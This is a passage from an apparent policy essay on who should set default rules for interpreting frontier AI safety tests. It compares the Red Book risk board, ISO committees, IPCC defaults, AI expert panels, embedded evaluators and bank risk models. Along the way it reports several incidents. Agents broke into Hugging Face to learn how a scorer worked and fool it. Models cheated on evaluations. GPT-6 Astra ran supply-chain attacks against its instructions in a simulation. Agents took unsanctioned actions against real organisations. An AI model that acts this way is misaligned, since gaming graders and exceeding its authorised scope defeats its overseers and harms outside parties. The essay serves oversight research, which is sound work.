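A tester would then vary the inputs at random, estimate the failure rate and calculate an upper bound on it. The system passes only if the upper bound is no higher than δ. This is a default inference rule, and a cautious one, because having less evidence raises the upper bound and makes the system less likely to pass. It also uses the top of the interval rather than the best estimate, a choice the EU's Code of Practice leaves open.

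The difficulty is how much testing such a rule can demand. Levy and Perl use a statistical result called Hoeffding's inequality. If a system never fails in n independent tests, and the tester accepts a probability α that the bound is wrong, the system passes when

n ≥ ln(1/α) / (2δ²).

With α at 1% and δ at one failure in 1,000, the inequality requires about 2.3 million tests. Levy and Perl's braking example uses aviation's figure of one in a billion, which would require about 2.3 × 10^18 tests, or 73 years at a billion tests a second. They acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative. If the system passes every test, a sharper formula, ln(1/α)/δ, requires only 4.6 billion, which is conceivable for images but impractical for tasks that take an AI agent hours. Levy and Perl use the braking system as an illustration and have not certified a real one.

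The proposal covers high-risk AI in general and lists the governance of general-purpose models among the problems it leaves open. The method assumes random disturbances, so it does not measure what a determined attacker could do. Its guarantees also require the scores to follow a bell curve, and they often don't when testers add typing errors to a language model's input. More fundamentally, a model that helps someone build a weapon hasn't malfunctioned like a failed brake, because it may have done exactly what the user wanted. Still, a different method could keep the same division of labour, in which the public chooses how much risk to accept and a committee fixes in advance how to read the tests.

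### Does consensus produce the weakest rule?

ISO and IEC can adopt a standard that some members oppose, so their committees need not settle for the weakest rule everybody can accept, which is the usual objection to leaving rules to a committee of companies and countries. They define consensus as the absence of "sustained opposition" from an important part of the interests concerned, but add that such opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". The chair has to try to resolve it, and can proceed if that fails. In the later ballots, a vote against counts only if technical comments accompany it.

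Suppose only 20 countries vote on the safety margin for a capability threshold. The largest margin each would accept rises in equal steps, from 1.1 for the most reluctant country to 3.0 for the most willing. Unanimity would produce a margin of 1.1, and a simple majority could get 2.0. ISO's rule tolerates five votes against out of 20, so a margin of 1.6 could pass. Real committees probably end up somewhat lower, because they try to win over opponents before the vote.

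Vagueness is the bigger danger. A committee that can't agree on a margin can let every organization choose its own, and then nobody has a reason to vote against the standard. ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 look a lot like the result of that approach, although they were also meant to suit every kind of organization. If a legislature or regulator set the number, as Levy and Perl suggest, the committee could leave less undefined.

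The accounting boards that Gadinis prefers show that a standards organization can write firm defaults. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, has seven full-time members who must cut ties with their previous employers, and it decides by majority vote. The SEC recognises its standards, and listed companies fund the board through a compulsory fee. Since 1974 its rules have required companies to treat most research and development spending as an immediate cost, because the benefits are too uncertain to count as an asset. The international accounting board faced the same uncertainty but makes an exception for development spending, which a company must record as an asset once it meets six conditions, including technical feasibility and probable future benefits.

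Both are defaults in the full sense, and the international one specifies the evidence needed to depart from it. But small boards of full-time experts wrote them, and SC 42 works very differently.

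## The case for an independent scientific panel

The Red Book committee also wanted a small board of experts to write the rules, but it wanted the experts to be scientists and federal agencies to make the final decision. *Recommendations*, the book's final chapter (National Academies Press), recommends that Congress create a permanent Board on Risk Assessment Methods. The Board would draft default rules for judging toxic chemicals, and the agencies would adopt them after hearing from the public. The chapter is still the fullest statement of the case for having independent scientists write the rules. Congress never created the Board, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

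### Experts draft, officials adopt

The Board would work through a risk assessment one inference at a time. Where scientists generally agreed on an option, the Board would recommend it. Where they did not, it would rule out the options with no scientific support and describe how strong the support was for the others. (The committee itself split over whether the Board should then name a favourite, a dispute that Section 10 takes up.)

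Government officials would take the second step, because the committee thought people in public office should make the final choice. They would publish proposed guidelines for comment, then pick one default for every inference, including those for which the Board had found no clearly best option. A central authority such as the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy could coordinate the agencies so that they all adopted the same rules. Every revision would follow the same two steps.

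Cheating runs show how this might work for AI. METR scored GPT-5.6 Sol three ways, counting its cheating runs as successes, counting them as failures, and discarding them. An AI version of the Board could rule out counting a stolen answer as a success when the question is whether a model can do research. It might also set out the weaknesses of the other two methods, and a government agency would then choose between them. With the invented 50-hour threshold from Section 1, that choice decides whether Sol needs extra safeguards, but the agency would have made it in public, months before anyone tested Sol.

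The Board would also study how agencies used the guidelines and identify research that could make particular defaults unnecessary. The committee thought that people who had to write a rule for every gap in the science would know best which gaps mattered. That seems right for AI too. A board that had just argued about runs in which a model cheated would probably recommend funding long tasks that are harder to cheat on.

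The committee envisioned a modest Board of volunteers who would meet for a day or two each month and might serve staggered three-year terms. Most would be scientists in fields such as toxicology and biostatistics, with some people from law, ethics and the social sciences. Some members would have experience with the regulatory programmes. The Board would be reviewed after six to eight years to see whether it was worth keeping.

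### What the Board could not do

The committee barred the Board from assessing individual chemicals, reviewing other people's assessments of them, or settling disputes over them. By contrast, two other plans of the time would have moved risk assessment to a central science panel outside the agencies. One came from the American Industrial Health Council, a business group that sent people from Monsanto and Procter & Gamble to speak to the committee, and the other was a House bill, H.R. 638. The committee rejected both plans and proposed its own central board, but the Science News headline *NAS Opposes Central Risk-Deciding Panel* (1983) covered only the rejection.

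The committee gave practical reasons. Eminent volunteers who meet once a month are a poor fit for daily casework. The agencies have to answer for their decisions, so they should keep doing the analysis behind those decisions, and a second body doing the same work would waste money. The committee also looked at how several agencies organised their assessors and found no clear evidence that moving assessors further from policy staff protected their work from policy influence.

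Another reason, which matters more for defaults, is that the committee wanted scientists to argue about general rules separately from fights over a single chemical, where everyone can see which answer helps which side. Under this arrangement, an AI board would have decided beforehand what an assessor must conclude when tests are inconclusive. It would have had no say in whether GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level or whether Claude Mythos 5 crossed Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons.

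This protection would be weaker for AI than it was for chemicals. Agencies regulate thousands of chemicals, so a rule about rat tumours affects no single firm very much. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and any board member could guess whose model a new rule on cheating would affect first.

### Choosing a home for the Board

The committee set four criteria for where to put the Board. Professional excellence meant attracting the best scientists in the country. Facility with policy questions meant being able to handle studies whose results have large political consequences. Permanence would let the Board start quickly and stay in place to revise its rules. Independence would make the Board credible, which the committee thought was necessary to overcome the distrust of the time.

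| Possible home | What it offered | Why the committee turned it down |
|---|---|---|
| White House science and budget offices | A strong position from which to make agencies respond | Little independence, and a greater chance of mixing science with policy |
| Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress | An existing office that studied technology | Members of Congress governed it, and the guidelines might contradict their policy positions |
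| National Toxicology Program | Experience with the science of risk assessment | It was already busy coordinating the government's tests of chemicals |
| Special national or presidential commission | Eminent scientists and a balance of viewpoints | No permanence and no policy experience |
| Professional societies | Members with scientific training | Little familiarity with policy studies |

The first three candidates were also part of the government. The committee wanted a board that could draw on scientists anywhere and would not seem to follow the administration in power. It also worried that helping to draft the guidelines would make it harder for agencies to regulate in the meantime.

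That left the National Academy of Sciences and its operating arm, the National Research Council, which the committee judged to meet all four criteria. The committee's judgement on the Office of Technology Assessment looks sound in hindsight, because Congress closed the office in 1995 and a Board housed there would have lasted about a decade.

The committee's choice of the Academy was less impartial than it looks, because the committee belonged to the National Research Council. The Council's chairman, Frank Press, seems to have been aware of the problem. The Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) opens with his letter to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had paid for the study. He wrote that the proposal came strictly from the committee's own deliberations. The Academy had not agreed to take the job, since he also wrote that its governing bodies would consider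 any request to set up the Board "de novo" (from scratch).

### Who wrote the guidelines instead

The EPA adopted the idea of guidelines but did without the Board. According to the EPA's *Reports and guidance documents; availability, etc.: Carcinogen Risk Assessment*, an internal task force accepted the recommendation to write inference guidelines, and the agency's own scientists began work in 1984. The EPA issued its cancer guidelines in 1986. The EPA also describes the Risk Assessment Forum, a standing group of its senior scientists that was meant to reach agreement on controversial questions and put the result into agency guidance. This was much of the Board's job, but the Forum's members worked for the regulator. The White House science office, which the committee had rejected as a home for the Board, published a government-wide review of the science of carcinogens in 1985.

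The EPA had drafted its own default rules before, and the history of the first set illustrates the committee's concern. Barnard, McClellan and Morgan (2001), in *The Time Has Come for Reconsidering the Role of Generic Default Assumptions*, trace them to Umberto Saffiotti, a scientist at the National Cancer Institute. Testifying in a pesticide case in the early 1970s, he reduced the science of cancer to a list of general principles. In a later case, EPA lawyers asked the hearing officer to accept those principles as facts that needed no further proof, but the hearing officer refused. The EPA then adopted general principles in its 1976 interim guidelines, and these eventually became its defaults.

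Barnard and colleagues have an interest in telling this story. Two were lawyers at a Washington firm, the third, McClellan, had been president of the Chemical Industry Institute of Toxicology, and all three wanted the EPA to rely less on cautious defaults. Saffiotti's principles may have been good science. Still, a regulator had turned its litigation position into a general rule, and no outside body was responsible for checking whether the rule was sound.

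In 1994, the National Academies committee thought the EPA had acted reasonably in issuing guidelines, but found that it had not explained the scientific and policy basis for its defaults. Outsiders therefore could not judge the defaults or tell when a new one was needed. Spelling out the assumptions behind each option was first on the missing Board's list of tasks. In the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993), Warner North, who had sat on the Red Book committee, complained that regulators rarely replaced a default with more detailed science, even in major decisions. The Board was supposed to notice such patterns, though it might not have been able to change them, since it would have had no say in individual cases.

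Congress returned to the subject in 1990, when it ordered the Academy review that led to the 1994 report and created a temporary commission on risk assessment and management. The Red Book committee had rejected this kind of commission because it was not permanent. The commission had ten members, according to Kreeger's *Long-Awaited Risk Assessment Commission Finally Ready To Convene*, and it reported in 1997. The EPA proposed a revision of the cancer guidelines in 1996 that was still unfinished in 2001 (see Section 9).

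The EPA's record shows that a regulator's own scientists can produce workable defaults within about three years, but it is not evidence for or against the Board.

### Three panels on AI

Governments have since set up several expert panels on AI. Three come close enough to the Board to compare with it.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Secretary-General proposed the members after an open call for candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with the United States voting against.

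The EU's AI Act established a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office. The European Commission selects up to 60 members for their expertise and their independence from AI providers.

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition. About 30 countries, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD, appoint people to an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the writers control the text. The UK AI Security Institute provides the staff.

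| Panel | Mandate | Who chooses the members | Publication | Power to recommend a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Book's Board (never created) | Draft and revise default rules | The Academy, by its usual procedures | Guidelines, with periodic revisions | Yes, and agencies would have to consider it |
| UN panel | Summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, outside the military | The Secretary-General proposes, the General Assembly appoints | One summary report a year | None, because the report must be "non-prescriptive" |
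| EU scientific panel | Advise the AI Office on evaluation methods and on which models pose systemic risk, and alert it to dangers | European Commission | No fixed schedule | It can advise on methods, and the Commission decides |
| International AI Safety Report | Summarise the evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI | The chair picks the writers, governments name the advisers | Full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, with two short updates between them | None, because it makes no policy recommendations |

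All three would probably pass the Red Book committee's test of professional excellence, though the UN panel would have more difficulty than the others. Its 40 seats have to cover subjects from jobs to education and represent regions fairly, so few are likely to go to people who know how METR fits a curve.

They differ more in permanence. The EU panel is established by statute and the UN panel by a General Assembly resolution, whose terms the Assembly could change by another vote. The International AI Safety Report has neither a statute nor a resolution, and continues as long as governments keep commissioning it.

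The EU has the strictest independence rule. Its experts must be independent of any provider of AI systems, may not take instructions from anybody, and must publicly declare their interests. But the Commission appoints them, and the regulator they advise is part of the Commission. The Red Book committee wanted more separation than that. Governments vote on who sits on the UN panel. Britain pays for much of the International AI Safety Report, although this is not very different from the FDA paying for the Red Book.

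The panels differ most in their ability to handle policy questions. The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report are instructed to stay out of policy. The first edition of the International AI Safety Report described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may impose useless measures, and governments that wait for proof may act too late. A default inference rule is one way out, because it specifies what to conclude in the meantime. The report recommended no such rule, as its mandate required.

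The EU panel is therefore the closest match to the Board, but its duties are almost the reverse. It can send the AI Office a formal alert about a single model, and the Commission can appoint its members to evaluate one. The Red Book committee kept this kind of casework away from its Board. The EU panel has no clear mandate to draft general rules, though its legal tasks include helping to develop methods for evaluating what models can do.

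That wording is probably broad enough. For example, the AI Office could ask the panel whether a company applying the Code of Practice's safety margin should use the best estimate or the top of the confidence interval. The Office could then publish the answer for comment and put it into its guidelines. This would follow the Red Book's two steps closely and would need no new law.

### Members with ties to the labs

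Much of the best research on frontier models happens inside the companies that build them, so many of the excellent scientists a panel would want work for those companies, used to, or receive grants and computing credits from them. The UN's rules oddly exclude its own employees but not those of AI companies, although members do have to disclose conflicts of interest.

The Red Book committee also accepted some ties to interested parties. Its 14 members included H. M. D. Utidjian, who worked for the chemical company American Cyanamid, and Franklin Mirer, who worked for the United Auto Workers union. The committee proposed a recusal rule for the outside panels that would review each agency's assessments. Company employees could serve, but nobody could help review a substance if they or their employer had a substantial interest in it or had taken a public position on it.

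Recusal suits a panel that judges one chemical at a time, since a member from American Cyanamid can sit out that company's cases and help with the rest. It does not suit a board that writes general rules for a few AI companies, because every lab has an interest in every rule. An OpenAI employee who followed the recusal rule honestly would miss nearly the whole agenda. The ban on people who have taken public positions would be just as awkward, because so many leading AI researchers have signed open letters about the technology's dangers.

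The EU's approach works better here. Nobody with a current tie to a provider gets a vote, but lab employees can still submit evidence and explain their methods to the voting members. The Red Book committee worked in much the same way when it heard from Shell, Union Carbide and the drug makers' association. This answers the objection about votes, but the panel loses some knowledge, an effect discussed in Section 7. Labs can also still influence the panel in a subtler way, because if the only person who understands a test is the lab employee explaining it, the panel may simply accept the explanation.

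Former employees and grant-holders are a harder problem, and I doubt any rule gets them exactly right.

Banning anyone who has ever taken a lab's money would exclude much of the field, so public declarations of interest are probably the best compromise.

### Panels that only summarise

The other objection is that a panel that only summarises evidence writes no defaults. This is true of the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report. The 1994 National Academies committee made a similar point about chemicals, saying that guidelines that merely listed the plausible options, without choosing among them, would be "virtually useless". But the committee declined to recommend principles for choosing, because it thought the choice belonged to policymakers.

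But the limit comes from the mandate, and a panel with a different mandate can do more. Bengio, for example, recommends no policies as chair of the International AI Safety Report, yet he helped draft the EU's Code of Practice, whose safety margin is a cautious default.

Climate science offers a closer precedent. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is known for reports that summarise research and avoid telling governments what to do. It also writes the guidelines that countries use to calculate their greenhouse gas emissions, and these are full of defaults. Few countries can measure how much nitrous oxide rises from their fields, for instance. The IPCC's 2006 guidelines tell them to assume that 1% of the nitrogen in fertiliser escapes in that form. A country that spreads a million tonnes of nitrogen therefore reports

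1,000,000 × 0.01 × 44/28 ≈ 15,700 tonnes of nitrous oxide,

where 44/28 converts the weight of the nitrogen into the weight of the gas. The guidelines put the plausible range at 0.3% to 3%, a tenfold spread, and a country with good measurements of its own may use them instead.

This is a default inference rule that allows departures. Independent scientists drafted it, and governments gave it force when they agreed to use the guidelines for reporting under the Paris Agreement. If the General Assembly asked, the UN panel on AI could do similar work, perhaps without giving up its neutrality.

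The comparison is limited because the 1% figure is a best estimate, whereas many of the defaults people want for AI are deliberately cautious, such as treating a threshold as reached when nobody can rule it out. A neutral body can offer a best estimate fairly comfortably, but a panel that recommended a cautious default would be taking a view on how much risk the public should accept, and governments that voted for a "non-prescriptive" panel might well object.

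A panel also needs an institution to adopt what it drafts. Under the Red Book's plan, the agencies had to consider the Board's guidelines and choose a default for every inference. Nobody has a comparable duty to respond to the UN panel or the International AI Safety Report. In the United States, CAISI could only turn a panel's draft into voluntary guidance. In the EU, the Commission can bind providers, so a panel could draft a default and the Commission could adopt it now.

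## Can outsiders know enough to write the defaults?

Developers base their claim to expertise on holding most of the evidence about how frontier models behave in tests. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic explained why it was letting outside evaluators into its offices by comparing itself to a large bank, which knows its own risks better than any observer but still lets government examiners in. The comparison supports giving outsiders access at least as well as it supports leaving the rules to insiders.

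Outside evaluators agree that they currently see too little. Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders have mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which began much earlier in development. GovAI adds in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the danger depends partly on how a company uses and controls its models internally. Both groups think outsiders with enough access would find things developers miss.

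### Access by permission

The government institutes work with developers by agreement. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with both CAISI and AISI, and AISI also has arrangements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. These arrangements can be productive. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving CAISI early access to ChatGPT agent. CAISI later found two previously unknown security flaws in the released product.

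*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July 2026 Council on Foreign Relations article whose three writers include former AI chiefs of the National Security Agency and NIST, describes the weakness of these arrangements. Companies grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements, and one release at a time, so an institute that embarrasses a company may risk losing access to its next model. The article also says that people who can test frontier models well increasingly work for the companies, and that there is no settled science of measuring these models, which limits the insiders too.

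METR gets more access than most outsiders, on terms that vary from job to job, and takes no payment for this work beyond access and computing credits. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, it received the unredacted text, a draft of the company's internal review, and interviews with key employees. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR published, but none had editorial control, according to a METR thread reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

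Outsiders have used this access to find problems. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI in October, with a similar result.

### The embedded evaluators

On 12 September, Dario Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company, and no payment that depended on their findings.

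By 15 October, six employees of the outside evaluator METR had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to those redactions without revealing what was removed.

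OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four groups, whose reports are still to come. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out what each will study, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes the restrictions. The table covers these four and the two nonprofits at Anthropic. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, which belongs to its commercial partner Accenture.

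| Evaluator and host | Subject | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Narrow redactions, no veto |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| METR at OpenAI | Model behaviour and monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
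| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI may withhold information and chooses which staff Apollo can interview |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models during training | Terms are vague, and OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

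In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and its choice of partners but argues that it falls short of what Altman promised. That seems right. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (NPR, reposted by HeadTopics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

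Access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

Even with good terms, there may be too few outsiders to do the work. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs responds to Anthropic's comparison with banks by noting that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. He argues that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

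### What METR learned about the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI knew that its agents had broken into Hugging Face before it invited METR to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR employees and a Redwood researcher found in six days on OpenAI's premises. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

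OpenAI reported in July that the agents broke in to steal solutions to a cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder. METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, as part of a wider effort to fool it. A default rule that discounts a score only when a model has stolen the answers would not apply to a model that tampers with the grading.

METR depended on OpenAI for nearly all its evidence. OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered and supplied the agents' messages, about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, and roughly $400,000 of computing credits. METR could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. The inquiry did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its plans for fixing the problem, or how the behaviour had arisen in training.

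The choice of data also affected the findings. On its first two visits, METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR noted the gaps, OpenAI invited it back and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of them repeats, from agents that had used the message board, and METR substantially revised its report. If OpenAI had been less willing to help, METR would have had no way to fill the gaps and would have published a poorer account.

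There was too much material for three people to read, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the incident had run on the same model, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them.

It is hard to establish how much of this OpenAI already knew, because its own inquiry was still running and METR describes the two sides' understanding as developing together. OpenAI then drew on METR's work for its own report. The case is good evidence that outsiders can improve a developer's account of its own model, but little evidence that they could have produced that account alone.

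### What AISI learned about GPT-6 Astra

AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra is a stronger case for outsiders because its result differed from those of the developer's own tests. OpenAI's launch safety report described Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI had run both models through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour (about one per 1,600 tasks) and Sol received 73 (about one per 740).

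In a simulated security test, AISI checked whether the models attacked software outside the test's limits. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still attacked occasionally after AISI clarified the limits in the instructions.

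The two results are compatible, because a model could easily behave better on OpenAI's tasks, which resembled its staff's daily work, than in a hacking exercise. Neither set of tests alone shows how much weight to give the other, so an assessor would need a default, such as relying on the worse result until somebody explains the difference.

AISI needed less from the developer than METR did. OpenAI gave AISI the model before release, and the tests ran without the filters that normally block hacking. OpenAI learned the result from AISI's test and included it in its launch material. OpenAI did have one warning of its own, from a simulation that flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for login credentials.

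The main weakness is that Astra may have noticed the environment was simulated and behaved differently as a result. AISI still thought the model might attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

AISI also had experience that OpenAI lacked. In July, agents in one of AISI's cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to its *Incident Report*. According to OpenAI, only two of the 19 events AISI identified involved an OpenAI model, and the rest involved another lab's. AISI has since concluded that past incidents are valuable for deciding what to test for. The episode also gives developers a fair reason to be careful about who they let test their models.

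### Judging a model and writing a rule

Judging Astra required access to it before its release and without its filters, whereas writing a general rule requires knowing how tests tend to go wrong, in which direction and by how much. Some rules depend more than others on private access for that knowledge.

Writing a rule about cheating takes very little inside knowledge. METR published all three ways of scoring Sol and how each affected the result, and AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A statistician with no contacts at any lab could draft a sensible default from these reports.

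A rule about the size of a safety margin needs numbers, but outsiders can collect many of them. AISI has shown that giving AI agents more computing power in a test changes their measured ability, and anyone with enough money can repeat such experiments on released models. Outsiders also have an advantage in that they can pool results from several developers. Suppose the author sets the margin at the largest elicitation gap yet found in any model. If new models resemble old ones in this respect, the chance that the next model's gap exceeds the largest of n earlier gaps is

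1 / (n + 1).

A developer that relies on four of its own models would set too small a margin one time in five, compared with one time in 21 for an outsider with data on 20 models from several developers. This assumes that the gap does not grow as models become more capable. It could well grow, but that would make the developer's estimate worse too.

Private access matters most for rules about models still inside the company. METR's higher estimate of Anthropic's speed-up came from counting unreleased models, which nobody outside could have done without the company's data. But once METR published the discrepancy, anyone could propose a rule that unreleased models count. The Hugging Face investigation had the same effect. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way, and METR found that agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.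 An outside committee can now debate whether misbehaviour on an impossible task should count against a model, a question it would probably not have thought to ask before.

Whoever writes the default rules needs someone with private access to discover which gaps exist, but writing the rules that fill those gaps takes much less access. The need for someone with access returns with each generation of models. AISI acknowledges that spotting failures with no precedent remains an open problem, and a committee that knew only published findings would always be writing rules for the previous year's failures. A panel could meet this need by having a few members, or a partner such as METR, with ongoing access and the right to publish.

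Approving exceptions to the defaults is harder for outsiders than writing them. A company seeking an exception will make claims about its own model that only someone who can examine the model can check. The body that grants exceptions therefore needs roughly the access METR now has at Anthropic, while the body that drafts the rules could rely mostly on public evidence.

### How to find out who knows more

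A blind comparison could settle much of this. Before anyone tests a new model, the developer's own team, embedded evaluators, and outsiders who have seen only public information would each write sealed predictions of the results. They might predict, for example, how often the model will exceed its instructions in a given exercise. A body that none of these groups controls would choose and run the tests.

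The simplest score is the squared difference between prediction and result. Suppose OpenAI had predicted that Astra would complete the simulated attack in 5% of runs and an outside group had predicted 20%. Both predictions are invented, but the result, 29.2%, is AISI's. The errors would be

(0.292 − 0.05)² ≈ 0.059 and (0.292 − 0.20)² ≈ 0.008,

so the outsiders would have done about seven times better on that question. One question proves almost nothing. The comparison would need dozens, spread over several models, because a group that misjudges a model once will probably misjudge it again.

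If developers clearly beat the embedded evaluators, the developers know something that access alone does not provide and should have a large part in the drafting. If the embedded evaluators did as well as the developers and the public group did worse, the difference would come from access, and little would be lost by having an independent author with access write the defaults. If the public group matched both, most of the expertise argument for leaving defaults to developers would fail.

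The closest example so far of such a prediction by outsiders was wrong. AISI spent five months building its hardest simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In results published on 1 December, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the network had no human defenders and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

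OpenAI looks better by comparison, because it had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" and the model broke into the network in every run it completed. OpenAI had tested Astra on a private benchmark of recent software flaws because it worried that the model might have seen the public one. But AISI may have made its prediction before it saw any version of Astra, and OpenAI published no forecast for the same test.

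Finding out who writes better rules would take more than predictions about a single model. Each group could receive the first test results of, say, 20 older models and draft a default rule for interpreting them. A referee would apply each rule and compare its verdicts with what later testing revealed, counting separately the dangerous models it cleared and the harmless ones it flagged. Later testing can also miss dangers, so the comparison would slightly favour lenient rules.

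Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims. A public running tally of how many held up would show how far developers' claims can be relied on without outside testing.

Anthropic and OpenAI have already done something similar. In August 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Adding sealed predictions to such an exchange would take little more work, but the companies would have to let somebody else choose the questions.

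## Do an author's interests bend the defaults?

Sealed predictions could show who knows most about a model, but a well-informed author can still pick the rule that suits its own interests. The question here is whether an author who gains from a lenient rule writes a more lenient one than an author with the same evidence who doesn't gain. That is narrower than asking whether AI companies are honest.

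Nobody can test this properly for frontier AI yet, because there are too few rules and models. Researchers in other fields have come close by studying banks that estimate the risk of their own loans, agencies that rate bonds for the companies selling them, and manufacturers that pay for research on their own products.

### Banks that measure their own risk

A bank has to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, known as capital, to absorb losses. Banks generally prefer to hold less capital. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, riskier loans required more capital, and a bank could estimate the risk with its own models once a supervisor had approved them. The main input was the probability that a borrower would default within a year.

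The bank had the best data and built the risk model, and a low risk estimate saved it money. A developer is in a similar position under its own safety framework.

For its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, asked 32 large banks to rate the same governments, banks and big companies. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed on how risky they were. The most extreme banks' estimates would have moved a typical bank's reported capital of 10% of risk-weighted assets by up to two percentage points in either direction. For 22 of the 32 banks, the difference was under one point.

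Labs could similarly agree on which of two models is more dangerous but disagree on whether either crosses a threshold. The exercise measured disagreement, though, and could not detect bias, because these borrowers rarely default and nobody knew the true risk.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, found a way to measure the bias. German supervisors approved banks' models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans whose capital requirements depended on its own estimates of default risk and others still waiting for approval, for which it also made estimates. A company might also borrow from two banks when only one bank's capital requirement depended on its own estimate. Both banks were predicting the same event, since a German company that defaults on one loan generally defaults on all of them.

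For the same company in the same year, estimates that affected required capital were 22% to 29% lower than estimates that did not. Correcting the lower estimates would have raised the required capital for a typical borrower by 12.5% to 17.5%.

| | Loans where the estimate set the capital | Loans still awaiting approval |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.76% | 2.62% |
| Share that actually defaulted | 2.59% | 2.17% |
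| Average interest rate | 8.76% | 7.92% |

The banks slightly overestimated risk when doing so cost them nothing, and underestimated it when that was profitable. They also charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests they knew those loans were riskier than reported. The interest figures come from a much smaller sample, but the pattern held for loans to the same company in the same period.

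Banks underestimated defaults most where doing so saved the most capital. Among the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, companies defaulted almost ten times as often as the banks predicted. Banks that were short of capital gave lower estimates for the same company than banks with plenty. Using actual default rates would have raised the required capital on the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

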